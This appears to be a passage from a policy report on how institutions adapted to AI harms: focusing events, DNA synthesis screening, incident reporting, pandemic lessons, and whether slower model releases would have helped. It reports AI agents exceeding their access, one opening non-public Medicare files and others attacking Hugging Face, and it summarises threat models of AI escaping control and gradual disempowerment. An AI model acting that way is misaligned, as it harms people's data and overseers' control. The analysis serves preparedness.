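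Birkland acknowledges the same difficulty in his own work. He calls events "potential" focusing events because researchers can tell how much an event mattered only from what happens afterwards, and he has usually looked at the next two years. By that standard, no one can judge how much the attack on Hugging Face mattered until July 2028.

The bias can also work in the other direction. Politicians like to present a bill alongside a victim, even if they have been drafting it for years. A law that came mainly from patient work may then be remembered as a reaction to one terrible case.

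### Does a shock get prepared drafts passed?

If gradual exposure leads people to draft rules and shocks lead institutions to adopt them, rules should come sooner when someone has already done the preparatory work. The timing should also depend on how many people have to agree.

| Event | What existed beforehand | Who had to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden calls | An inquiry and a 1991 law on automated calls | Five commissioners | 18 days |
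| Grok images | A bill on other AI rules | European Parliament and member states | About 7 months |
| Teenage suicides | No bill on companion chatbots in California | State legislature and governor | About 12 months |
| Sexual deepfakes | State laws and earlier federal bills | Both houses of Congress and the president | About 16 months |
| Hugging Face | A federal bill and several state laws | Both houses of Congress and the president | No law after 4½ months |

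The first three rows fit the theory. The FCC had already done most of the work and acted within weeks, while California had to write a bill and took a year.

The last two rows fit less well. Congress had plenty of material on deepfakes but still took longer than California. It also had a federal bill about the companies involved in the Hugging Face attack, the FRONTIER Act, when the attack became public. But a prepared draft and a shock weren't enough, because members disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws, and the attack gave neither side a reason to change its mind.

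The number of people who must agree seems to explain how institutions responded at least as much as preparation does. We would expect this from another essay in Baumgartner and colleagues, which ranks parts of the American government by how hard it is to get a decision through them and finds that the easier ones follow the public's priorities more closely. With five cases we can't separate the two explanations, and four and a half months is too short to conclude that Congress won't act.

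One institution, the EU's AI Office, was ready for the attack. It gained its investigative powers about two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, on a date that legislators had set in 2024. The Commission could later question OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents without a new law, because the slow legislative process had already produced one. This is good evidence that gradual preparation helped, even though the EU hadn't planned for this kind of attack.

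### Are rules made after a shock worse?

The four binding rules in the first table are narrower than the AI Act and SB 53. Each deals with a single kind of harm, whereas those two laws cover many. Part of the reason is that institutions act where they have the power to. After American school shootings, people blamed guns, video games, parents and many other things. Birkland found that Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security because it could legislate on those. For the same reason, the FCC's ruling covered a cloned voice in telephone calls but not the same voice on social media.

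A narrow rule can still be a good one. The Take It Down Act applies however the image was made, so it won't go out of date when image generators improve. But a set of rules like this leaves gaps wherever there hasn't yet been a scandal, which is a serious weakness if the next harm is much larger than the previous ones.

There is little sign that these narrow rules are less durable than broad ones. The broad measures have had more trouble so far. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The House vote on Take It Down suggests that narrow rules face less opposition. But the narrow rules are very new, and the EU's ban had only just begun to apply in December 2026.

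The FCC's ruling is the most fragile of the four because it rests on the agency's reading of an old law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided, in a case about junk faxes, that federal trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of that law. A company sued over AI calls can therefore argue that the FCC misread it.

Baumgartner and colleagues observe that changes tend to last when they create new institutions, which carry on after the public has lost interest. The White House Accord might eventually create one, since Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Without a body that can check their promises, the accord depends on six companies continuing to keep them once the attack is no longer news.

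## Does coping with present-day harms prepare institutions for catastrophes?

Only some of what institutions have learned from fake phone calls, hacking and chatbot-related suicides would help them in a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, an attack that shuts down a country's power grid, or an AI system that people can no longer control. Testing skills and legal powers should carry over fairly well. Some other defences have no everyday use, so governments have to build them specifically for catastrophes, and their record of doing so is poor.

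### The case that practice carries over

If a regulator opens an office to receive reports of AI incidents, the first year's reports might mostly concern leaked data and a few agents that got into the wrong computer. When something much worse happens, companies will already know whom to call, and the office will have staff who can understand a technical report. Skill at testing models should also carry over to more serious harms. Liability may help too, since a company that has paid damages for a small harm has a reason to prevent larger ones.

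Methods can also move from one field to another. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could evade the software that checks orders for synthetic DNA. Following a practice from cybersecurity, they told the software's makers privately and published only after most had improved it. The updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

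In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should deal with AI misuse mainly through resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some models. Kapoor and Narayanan object that such measures restrict people who have done nothing wrong and, as Toner also argues, can only buy time. If a country relies on keeping models away from criminals, one discovery that makes training cheaper could remove its main defence.

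Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is cybersecurity. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down large shopping sites. People responded with safer browsers, automated testing, better patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Software that finds flaws on a scale no person could match has been free to download for years, and it became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They concede that this transition was painful, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

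They argue that in biology, AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make those harder to obtain now by screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments have done so little of this because resilience requires legislators, agencies and many other organisations to act together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Project Glasswing had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because one company could find the flaws but thousands of other people had to fix them.

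### Why a catastrophe may be different

Cybersecurity improved through a long series of attacks, and after each one, people could study what had happened and try again. A bank that stops 95% of fraudulent payments has done well, because it can absorb the losses from the rest. Suppose 20 people try to release an engineered pathogen, and a safeguard has a 95% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

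Several weaker safeguards can do better than one strong one. If three independent safeguards each stop 80% of attempts, only 0.8% get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and the chance that at least one of the 20 attempts succeeds falls to about 15%. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for many defences over one. But 15% is still far too high for an event that could kill millions, and safeguards in practice may not be independent. They can fail together if, for example, they all rely on the same list of pathogens.

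Catastrophes can also have different causes from the harms institutions are used to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish AI systems that pursue the wrong goals from deliberate misuse, careless organisations and competitive pressure. Making a model more obedient wouldn't help against misuse, where it may do exactly what its user asked, and checking users' identities does little to stop an agent from breaking out of a test.

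They accept that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy show institutions can learn to manage dangerous technologies. But they reply that institutions can improve and still fall further behind, and that even keeping pace isn't enough if the safeguards were too weak to begin with. They also acknowledge that a disaster can be terrible without being permanent, so the argument that there is no second attempt applies fully only to the most extreme cases.

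Toner proposed the adaptation buffer to deal with misuse, and excluded AI systems that escape human control. People have long dealt with the misuse of powerful tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. A buffer also gives less protection when the model itself is the danger, because its developer is exposed from the first day. Even for misuse, Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

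### Can gradual change itself be the danger?

OpenAI's case for small steps assumes that people can correct course between steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that small steps could remove that ability. People influence governments and markets partly by voting and shopping, and partly because governments and markets need them. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, and its soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI did most of the work, the state could be funded by taxes on AI profits, much as some states are funded by oil, and it would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

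This could happen without any AI disobeying anyone. A firm hands decisions over to AI because its competitors have done so, and each step looks reasonable to the people taking it.

On this account, adapting to a present-day harm could make the larger problem worse. Suppose AI puts millions of people out of work and the government pays them a generous income. The harm is lower, so society has adapted by this report's definition. But those people can no longer strike, they pay little tax, and they depend on the state for their livelihood. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking such losses of influence directly, for example by measuring how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI. They don't claim to have a solution and think nobody has a plausible plan.

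In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that accounts like this treat the public as onlookers. They include feedback that makes the situation worse but leave out strikes, protests and political movements that could slow or reverse it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. People whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. Jedlička also expects the EU, China and the United States to develop differently because their institutions are so different.

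The screenwriters' strike and the growing worry among young Americans support the claim that people won't stay passive. But the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and that societies may not keep correcting themselves as they have in the past. The critique makes it seem less likely that people will lose power without conflict, though conflict is a poor substitute for preparation.

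### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence as text. To screen the order, the company compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and if it finds a match, it looks into the customer and the intended use. Screening is useful whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook, so governments didn't need to predict anything about AI to see why it was worth doing.

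The danger of synthetic DNA became clear in 2002, when scientists announced that they had used it to make poliovirus. In the mid-2000s, companies developed screening software for voluntary use. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice since then as a series of reactive steps.

In April 2024 the White House made nucleic acid synthesis screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework. While they worked on it, suppliers had until 13 October 2026 to start detecting sequences with dangerous functions, even those that don't resemble anything on a government list. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear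 Playbook* that the promised guidance still hadn't appeared on 2 October.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. New laboratory machines that make DNA must not run jobs that approved screening software hasn't authorised. A researcher's whole institution can lose its funding for a violation.

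These are much stronger requirements than before, but they take full effect only in October 2027, nearly five years after ChatGPT's release. They also have several gaps:

- **Private customers.** Companies and individuals without federal money aren't covered, and a supplier that serves only them can skip screening.
- **Short fragments.** The biologist Kevin Esvelt warns that an attacker could order pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from several suppliers and join them, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.
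- **Old machines.** The rules apply to new laboratory machines. Manufacturers don't have to buy back the ones already in use.
- **Money.** NIST, the American standards agency, must write the standards and test the software, but only if it has the funds.

Suppliers themselves want a wider law. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes that screening takes time and sometimes loses his company revenue, while a competitor that skips it may win the order. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for legislation, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a Senate bill from January that would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene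 synthesis providers to screen orders. The House has a similar bill. Neither had passed by mid-November, and NTI was already aiming for the next Congress.

Europe is further behind on binding rules. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with new biosecurity safeguards in December 2025, but Parliament and the member states hadn't begun formal negotiations by June, according to Mondaq's *Bridging the Gap*, a briefing on the proposal. Britain appears to have only voluntary guidance, published in October 2024. American rules may have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American laboratories. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that this commercial incentive, rather than diplomacy, could spread screening worldwide.

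Industry, scientists and both American parties have agreed on screening mail-order DNA, but governments have still taken more than two decades to make part of it compulsory. This is most likely because nobody has yet used mail-order DNA to kill people on a large scale, so there are no bereaved parents to testify in Congress. Experience with everyday AI harms did little to make up for their absence.

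Work on DNA screening may still help with other dangers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, argue that it is teaching people how to verify customers and write standards for other risky technologies. They work for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit that promotes screening, but they admit that AI agents and new ways of joining short DNA fragments are making screening less effective. They also say they know of nobody who works full-time on securing laboratory DNA machines.

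### Incident reporting and the Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

Most of the delay probably came before OpenAI knew about the incident. OpenAI found out at least 44 days after it happened, then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, it would have done little to shorten the first delay, and the report would still have come 47 to 77 days after the incident.

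It isn't clear that any existing deadline applied. California's SB 53 requires companies to report to California, and mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. New York's law wasn't in force. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report a breach it doesn't know about. A company could follow all these laws and still not tell a foreign government about an incident for weeks.

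OpenAI was much quicker in the Hugging Face case, tracing the attack to its own agents four days after the victim made it public. It may have found the Australian incident while searching its records in response to that attack. This suggests that companies can investigate quickly once someone reports a problem, but are worse at noticing misbehaviour that nobody else has reported.

That weakness matters more for catastrophes than the Medicare files do. People would notice a blackout immediately, but the steps leading up to it might look much like an agent opening a few files it shouldn't. The ability to catch such small incidents within hours would therefore help with catastrophes too. A reporting channel is less useful until companies have that ability and the law says which small incidents they must report and to whom.

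### What SARS and MERS taught

Pandemics are a better test of whether coping with smaller harms prepares institutions for catastrophes, because several countries had recently dealt with a smaller outbreak before COVID-19. SARS, in 2003, and MERS, which reached South Korea in 2015, are caused by viruses related to the one that causes COVID-19. In October 2019, two months before the first known COVID-19 cases, the Global Health Security Index, which NTI helped produce, had also ranked 195 countries by preparedness.

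| Place | Earlier outbreak | Rank in 2019 | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No major one | 1 | over 1,000 |
| Britain | No major one | 2 | over 1,000 |
| Canada | SARS, 44 deaths | 5 | about 410 |
| South Korea | MERS, 38 deaths | 9 | about 18 |
| New Zealand | No major one | 35 | about 5 |
| Taiwan | SARS, dozens of deaths | not ranked | under 1 |

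South Korea is the clearest example of how experience can help. During the MERS outbreak, it had too few tests and was slow to trace contacts. It then changed the law to let officials approve new tests in an emergency and to give investigators access to phone and payment records. It approved its first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, when it had fewer than 20 known cases. Taiwan set up a central epidemic command after SARS and began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019.

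Canada had the worst SARS outbreak outside Asia and a long public inquiry afterwards. But the government let part of its emergency stockpile expire, and in 2019 it threw away about two million masks without replacing them. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS but handled COVID-19 very well, partly because it is a remote island country and closed its border early. So experience of an earlier outbreak was neither necessary nor sufficient for handling COVID-19 well.

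A reporting channel can fail when the people who are supposed to use it have reasons not to, as happened in China. After SARS, China built a system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to national officials. But in December 2019, according to The New York Times, hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local officials who didn't want to pass on bad news, and national officials learned of the outbreak from leaked documents. AI companies can have similar reasons not to report problems.

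Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, having planned mostly for influenza. If plans for one respiratory virus transferred so imperfectly to another, plans for AI-written fraud are unlikely to help much against a pathogen.

The index did badly as a forecast. A 2022 study of 177 countries in The Lancet found no meaningful relationship between its scores and infection or death rates, whereas countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. A 2023 study found that better-scoring countries did have lower mortality after adjusting for their older populations and more complete death records. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, but the adjustment is reasonable because countries that do little testing report fewer of their deaths. Even if that study is right, the United States did far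 worse than its score suggested. It is much easier to count laboratories and plans than to measure whether leaders will act on them, and a ranking of countries by their AI laws would have the same problem.

### Does worry about one risk crowd out the other?

In June 2023 an editorial in Nature argued that talk of an AI doomsday distracts people from the harm AI does today. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three online survey experiments, published in 2025, with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its immediate harms such as bias, or emphasised its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about each kind of risk.

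In one experiment, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. The random assignment and large sample make the experiment good evidence that worrying about one doesn't make people worry less about the other, at least in the short term.

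A voter can worry about both deepfakes and engineered viruses, but an official who assigns ten people to one has ten fewer for the other. Reading a few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage on a minister's priorities. Britain's safety institute dropped bias from its remit when the government told it to concentrate on security. NIST, which houses the US government's AI testing centre, now also has to set up DNA screening without guaranteed money. Researchers would have to follow staff and spending over several years to find out whether one risk crowds out the other in government.

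Hoes and Gilardi also tested whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harms. Whether concern about present harms displaces concern about catastrophe matters more for preparedness, since present harms produce victims, lawsuits and headlines every week.

### Which capacities would carry over?

The table sorts the main capacities by how useful they would be in a catastrophe. These are judgements based on the evidence above, and no one has yet tested most of them.

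| Capacity | Everyday use | Value in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | Catching one that opens private files | High, if it takes hours instead of weeks |
| Power to demand companies' records | Investigating incidents | High, if officials use it early |
| Staff who can test models | Measuring hacking skill | High for cyberattacks; biology and loss of control need other experts |
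| Fast patching | Stopping ordinary hackers | High for cyberattacks, none for a pathogen |
| Reporting channels | Learning from small failures | Moderate, because people must notice the problem and be willing to report it |
| Liability | Compensating victims | Low, because damages could exceed what any company can pay |
| Correcting rules after harm | Most of the laws passed after scandals | Low, if the first failure is the catastrophe |
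| DNA screening and vaccine stockpiles | Little or none | High, but governments must build them separately |

Some preparations for a catastrophe have everyday benefits that could help offset their cost. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王, wants more money for vaccine research and hospital readiness, which would save lives in a natural epidemic as well as a deliberate one.

The ability to manage without AI could be another. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the authority to shut down an AI system but no acceptable way to keep essential services running without it. A hospital can practise for this during an ordinary computer failure by admitting patients and ordering medicines on paper. If staff can't do this for an afternoon, being able to shut down the AI won't help the hospital much in an emergency.

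## What limited adaptation, and would a different release pattern have helped?

Most institutions that adapted slowly to AI had more than one reason. Lack of time explains much of what happened in cybersecurity, but much less in schools, legislatures and biosecurity, where people didn't do things they could have done at any point since 2022. Longer intervals between releases mainly help institutions that are short of time, so the reasons for slow adaptation affect whether developers should have released their models differently.

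### Was there too little time?

AI developers often attribute society's limited adaptation to the slowness of political institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares these institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and carry out.

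Lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because institutions mostly didn't finish even the tasks that don't depend on how good the models are. Britain's cyber agency was still repeating years-old advice in December 2026. Governments have had reason to screen DNA orders since 2002. A school could have moved its graded essays into the classroom in early 2023 and kept them there through every later release.

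Time was short for people whose work depends on the newest model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building its hardest cyber test, and GPT-6.2 Astra then passed it in all 12 attempts.

### Waiting for evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may get stuck with a measure that doesn't work, but one that waits for firm evidence leaves people exposed.

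Evidence emerges slowly partly because developers have most of it. They often don't publish the problems they find in their own tests, and their in-house models are more capable than any that outsiders can study. Tests before release also miss some harms. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, models trained to sound warm made errors such as giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

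The dilemma is a good reason to delay expensive or intrusive measures, but not to delay collecting evidence. Labour ministries and school districts could have started measuring AI's effects in 2023, before anyone knew whether they were harmful.

### Weak governments and changing rules

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan blame limited adaptation on the American government's limited ability to get things done. Over decades, the government has accumulated procedures and "veto points", stages at which somebody can block a decision. Work on resilience needs many bodies to act together, so it can stall at many points.

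Disagreement about the risks of AI can't fully explain why adaptation was limited. Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence is that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is often agree on some remedies, such as audits, transparency and legal protection for safety researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on these.

The EU managed to pass its AI Act with 27 countries involved, but many of those countries were then late to appoint anyone to supervise compliance.

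Governments also undid some of their own work. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, and President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order. The damage is easiest to see in DNA screening, where the White House ordered a replacement for the 2024 rules and delivered it 15 months late. Reversals can also lead companies to put off preparing for new laws. A company that spent 2025 preparing for Colorado's law wasted some of its effort and would have lost nothing by ignoring it. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies are now waiting for this reason.

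### Lobbying

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's proposals for AI legislation "regulatory capture", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. He means that large companies could afford to comply and start-ups couldn't. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and one of its main lobbyists then promised to revise it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The same article quotes a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, and that business loses power over an issue as the public starts to care about it.

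The record partly supports both views. European companies asked for a delay to the high-risk rules and got one, although late technical standards gave the EU another reason to grant it. But the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, even though the ban would have suited much of the industry. AI companies also want different things. Anthropic is asking Congress for rules, while the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, opposes a slowdown. Lobbying has probably affected the dates and details of AI laws more than whether they exist.

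### Whose job was it?

Many of AI's harms fall on people who neither made the system nor chose to use it. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure, because a company that doesn't bear the cost of a harm has less reason to prevent it. Responsibility is also divided among the model's developer, the firm that builds a product on it and the person who uses the product.

Institutions often responded quickly when one body had a clear job and the means to do it. Mozilla repaired Firefox within weeks, the American telecoms regulator ruled on cloned voices in 18 days, and the screenwriters' union had limits on AI in its contract within ten months of ChatGPT's release. Progress was much slower on open-source software, which depends on thousands of volunteers, and on laboratory DNA machines, whose security is apparently nobody's full-time job.

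This explanation fits more of the record than the others, but it's easy to identify a responsible body after it has succeeded. Responsible bodies can also fail. Canada's government was responsible for its emergency stockpile of masks and still let some of them expire.

### Is it better to start earlier or enforce faster?

*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, 2026) compares these two options with a simple mathematical model. One S-shaped curve represents the spread of AI, and another represents the coverage of the rules. The "social burden" is the area between the curves while the AI curve is higher.

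Kim assumes that:

- AI's spread follows training compute, which doubles every six months, and reaches its halfway point one year after ChatGPT's release.
- The rules reach 10% of full coverage after *L* years and 90% after another *D* years, so they are halfway there after *L* + *D*/2 years.
- For the EU AI Act, *L* is 1.67 years, from ChatGPT's release to the Act's entry into force, and *D* is two years.

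In the simulation, starting a year earlier reduces the burden by 64.2%, while carrying out the rules in one year instead of two reduces it by 30.3%.

We can get almost the same result by hand. The area between the two curves is roughly the distance between their halfway points, which is 2.67 − 1 = 1.67 years. Cutting *L* by a year moves the second halfway point a year earlier, which shortens that distance by 60%. Cutting *D* by a year moves it only half a year earlier, which shortens the distance by 30%. The two-to-one advantage of starting early therefore comes from the formula rather than from events in Europe.

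Kim accepts that the percentages illustrate a structure and aren't predictions, because the model rests on theoretical assumptions instead of historical data. The model also doesn't measure harm, so it can't show that any law reduced harm. It seems to assume that AI spread faster than it did. Its curve reaches 94% of its final level by November 2025, when about 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is very large.

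The meaning of "starting earlier" is also unclear. Kim describes it as beginning legislative discussions sooner, but measures *L* to the date the law entered into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and *L* was still 1.67 years. To match Kim's early scenario, the Act would have had to enter into force about eight months after the release. China's rules did so at roughly that time, but nobody has shown that China had 64% less harm as a result.

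Kim recommends issuing provisional guidelines quickly instead of waiting for a perfect law. That is sensible for rules that are easy to correct, but American schools had plenty of early guidance from their states and many hardly used it.

### Three ways to release the same models

We can compare what happened with two alternatives. In one, developers train models at the same speed but release only one generation every two years. In the other, they release every model, but each interval between releases after ChatGPT is twice as long as it was. The dates below are calculated from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

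| Pattern | First reasoning models | A model like Claude Mythos Preview | Time from ChatGPT to that model | Public warning from weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | September 2024 | April 2026 | 40 months | Many small steps |
| Fewer, larger releases | Late 2024 | Late 2026 | 48 months | One step, in 2024 |
| Intervals twice as long | Mid-2026 | August 2029 | 80 months | Many small steps |

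With releases two years apart, a school or ministry would have time to write a policy and train people to follow it before the next one. But each release would be a much larger step. The first would add about 30 points to Epoch AI's index, whereas the average step between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 was about two. The developers of curl had already fixed many bugs with the help of weaker AI tools before Mythos Preview examined their code. With releases only in 2022 and 2024, they would have had much less practice. Criminals would also have had to wait for better tools. Governments could still have tested unreleased models in private, but teachers and volunteer programmers would not have had that access.

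Doubling the time between releases looks better because it keeps the steps between models small. The European Commission's power to fine developers would have begun about a month after the first reasoning models came out, instead of almost two years after. It is less certain whether most institutions would have used the extra time.

We have one real example of a long interval, because GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 50 weeks from March 2023. In that time, China's rules took effect, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, Biden signed his order, Britain set up its institute and the screenwriters got their contract. But by that autumn, fewer than a quarter of American school districts had trained teachers on AI. Rule-makers used the interval well and schools mostly didn't. (It's an imperfect test, since ChatGPT had caused alarm just before the interval began and probably did more than the quiet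 year to produce those rules.)

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got a similar model. Open-source maintainers were patching about three a day of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. At that rate, another nine weeks would have added fewer than 200 patches, when Anthropic already had more than 23,000 candidate flaws. Microsoft, whose paid staff were fixing hundreds of flaws a month, could have fixed far more in the same time.

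Slower releases also don't mean slower development. If companies had doubled the intervals between releases but kept training at full speed, by late 2026 they would have had models about two years ahead of anything the public had seen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of OpenAI's own testing, so a later public release wouldn't have prevented the attack, and outsiders would have known less about what such agents could do.

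### The case for public releases

Defenders of gradual release can argue that without it there would have been less public concern, less expertise and less law by 2026. The political response to earlier releases supports them. GPT-3 got little political attention, but European legislators were drafting new duties within six months of ChatGPT's release. Private testing couldn't have taught people everything that public release did, because some harms, such as the errors of the warm-sounding models, may only appear when people use a system.

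*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Amodei compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. On this view, a year of delay would be more useful now than it was in 2023.

That may be right about research on AI's behaviour, but teachers, statisticians and DNA suppliers had plenty they could do in 2023. The argument also supports only some of the releases. Public concern in America rose sharply in the eight months after December 2022 and has barely changed since, so dozens of later models added little to it. A few public releases might have been enough to get people's attention. Specialists still learned something new from later models, especially about hacking.

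### The case that releases shortened the intervals

Critics reply that public releases also attracted users and rivals, which used up the time the releases were meant to provide. Altman gave them some evidence. In December 2025, he said on television that he was worried about "the rate of change" and that no other technology had spread so fast (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*). He wanted people to have time to adapt, and said "you could imagine us getting that wrong". The week before, he had reportedly declared a "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT faster, because Google and others were catching up.

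Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful company, has the same problem. It hopes to lead the field and so push others towards safer practices, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade because rivals copy Anthropic's racing as well as its safety practices, and those practices aren't good enough anyway.

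The timing fits the critics' account. In Epoch AI's data, the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and when a new model took the lead, it usually came from a different developer than the previous leader. But this doesn't prove that public releases caused the acceleration. Reasoning models contributed to it, and Kim's six-month doubling time for training compute comes from a 2022 study, so companies were already scaling up quickly before ChatGPT.

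ChatGPT could have both made legislators pay attention to AI and started an AI race that made their job harder. The best pattern for society might have been a few early public releases followed by much slower progress, but no single company could have arranged that.

### What developers now ask for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, which they said didn't exist yet.

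On 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face and partly because AI had begun to help build its successors. He believed that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI behave as intended. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

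Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress require audits and let the government block dangerous models. He also wants to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI's intelligence can exceed people's. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards. UA.News points out that OpenAI didn't say what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

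Companies may not be able to slow down together, because competition law could treat their agreement as a cartel. Amodei suggested the government might grant waivers, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). So the developers' plan for gaining time depends on quick action by Congress and the White House.

Anthropic has independently delayed the main training of its next model for at least six weeks, until January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay because they never saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic released new models in September and November as usual. Anthropic's October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that this makes the delay itself believable, because false statements to investors carry legal risk.

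### What would society do with an extra year or two?

Developers mostly want the time for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use it mainly to improve operations, align models with human values, study how models work inside, and test them. He also mentions time for public debate, but in much less detail.

Anthropic's six weeks show what a company can do with a short delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it has moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These are the company's own figures, and many of the vulnerabilities may have been minor. Anthropic could also choose the tasks and assign people to them, which nobody can do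 for society as a whole.

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before using a model for AI research would give testers and security teams enough time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, and large companies usually need two to six weeks to test a software update. The wait is too short for a school system or a parliament to adapt, and it wouldn't necessarily delay public releases, because it applies to research use.

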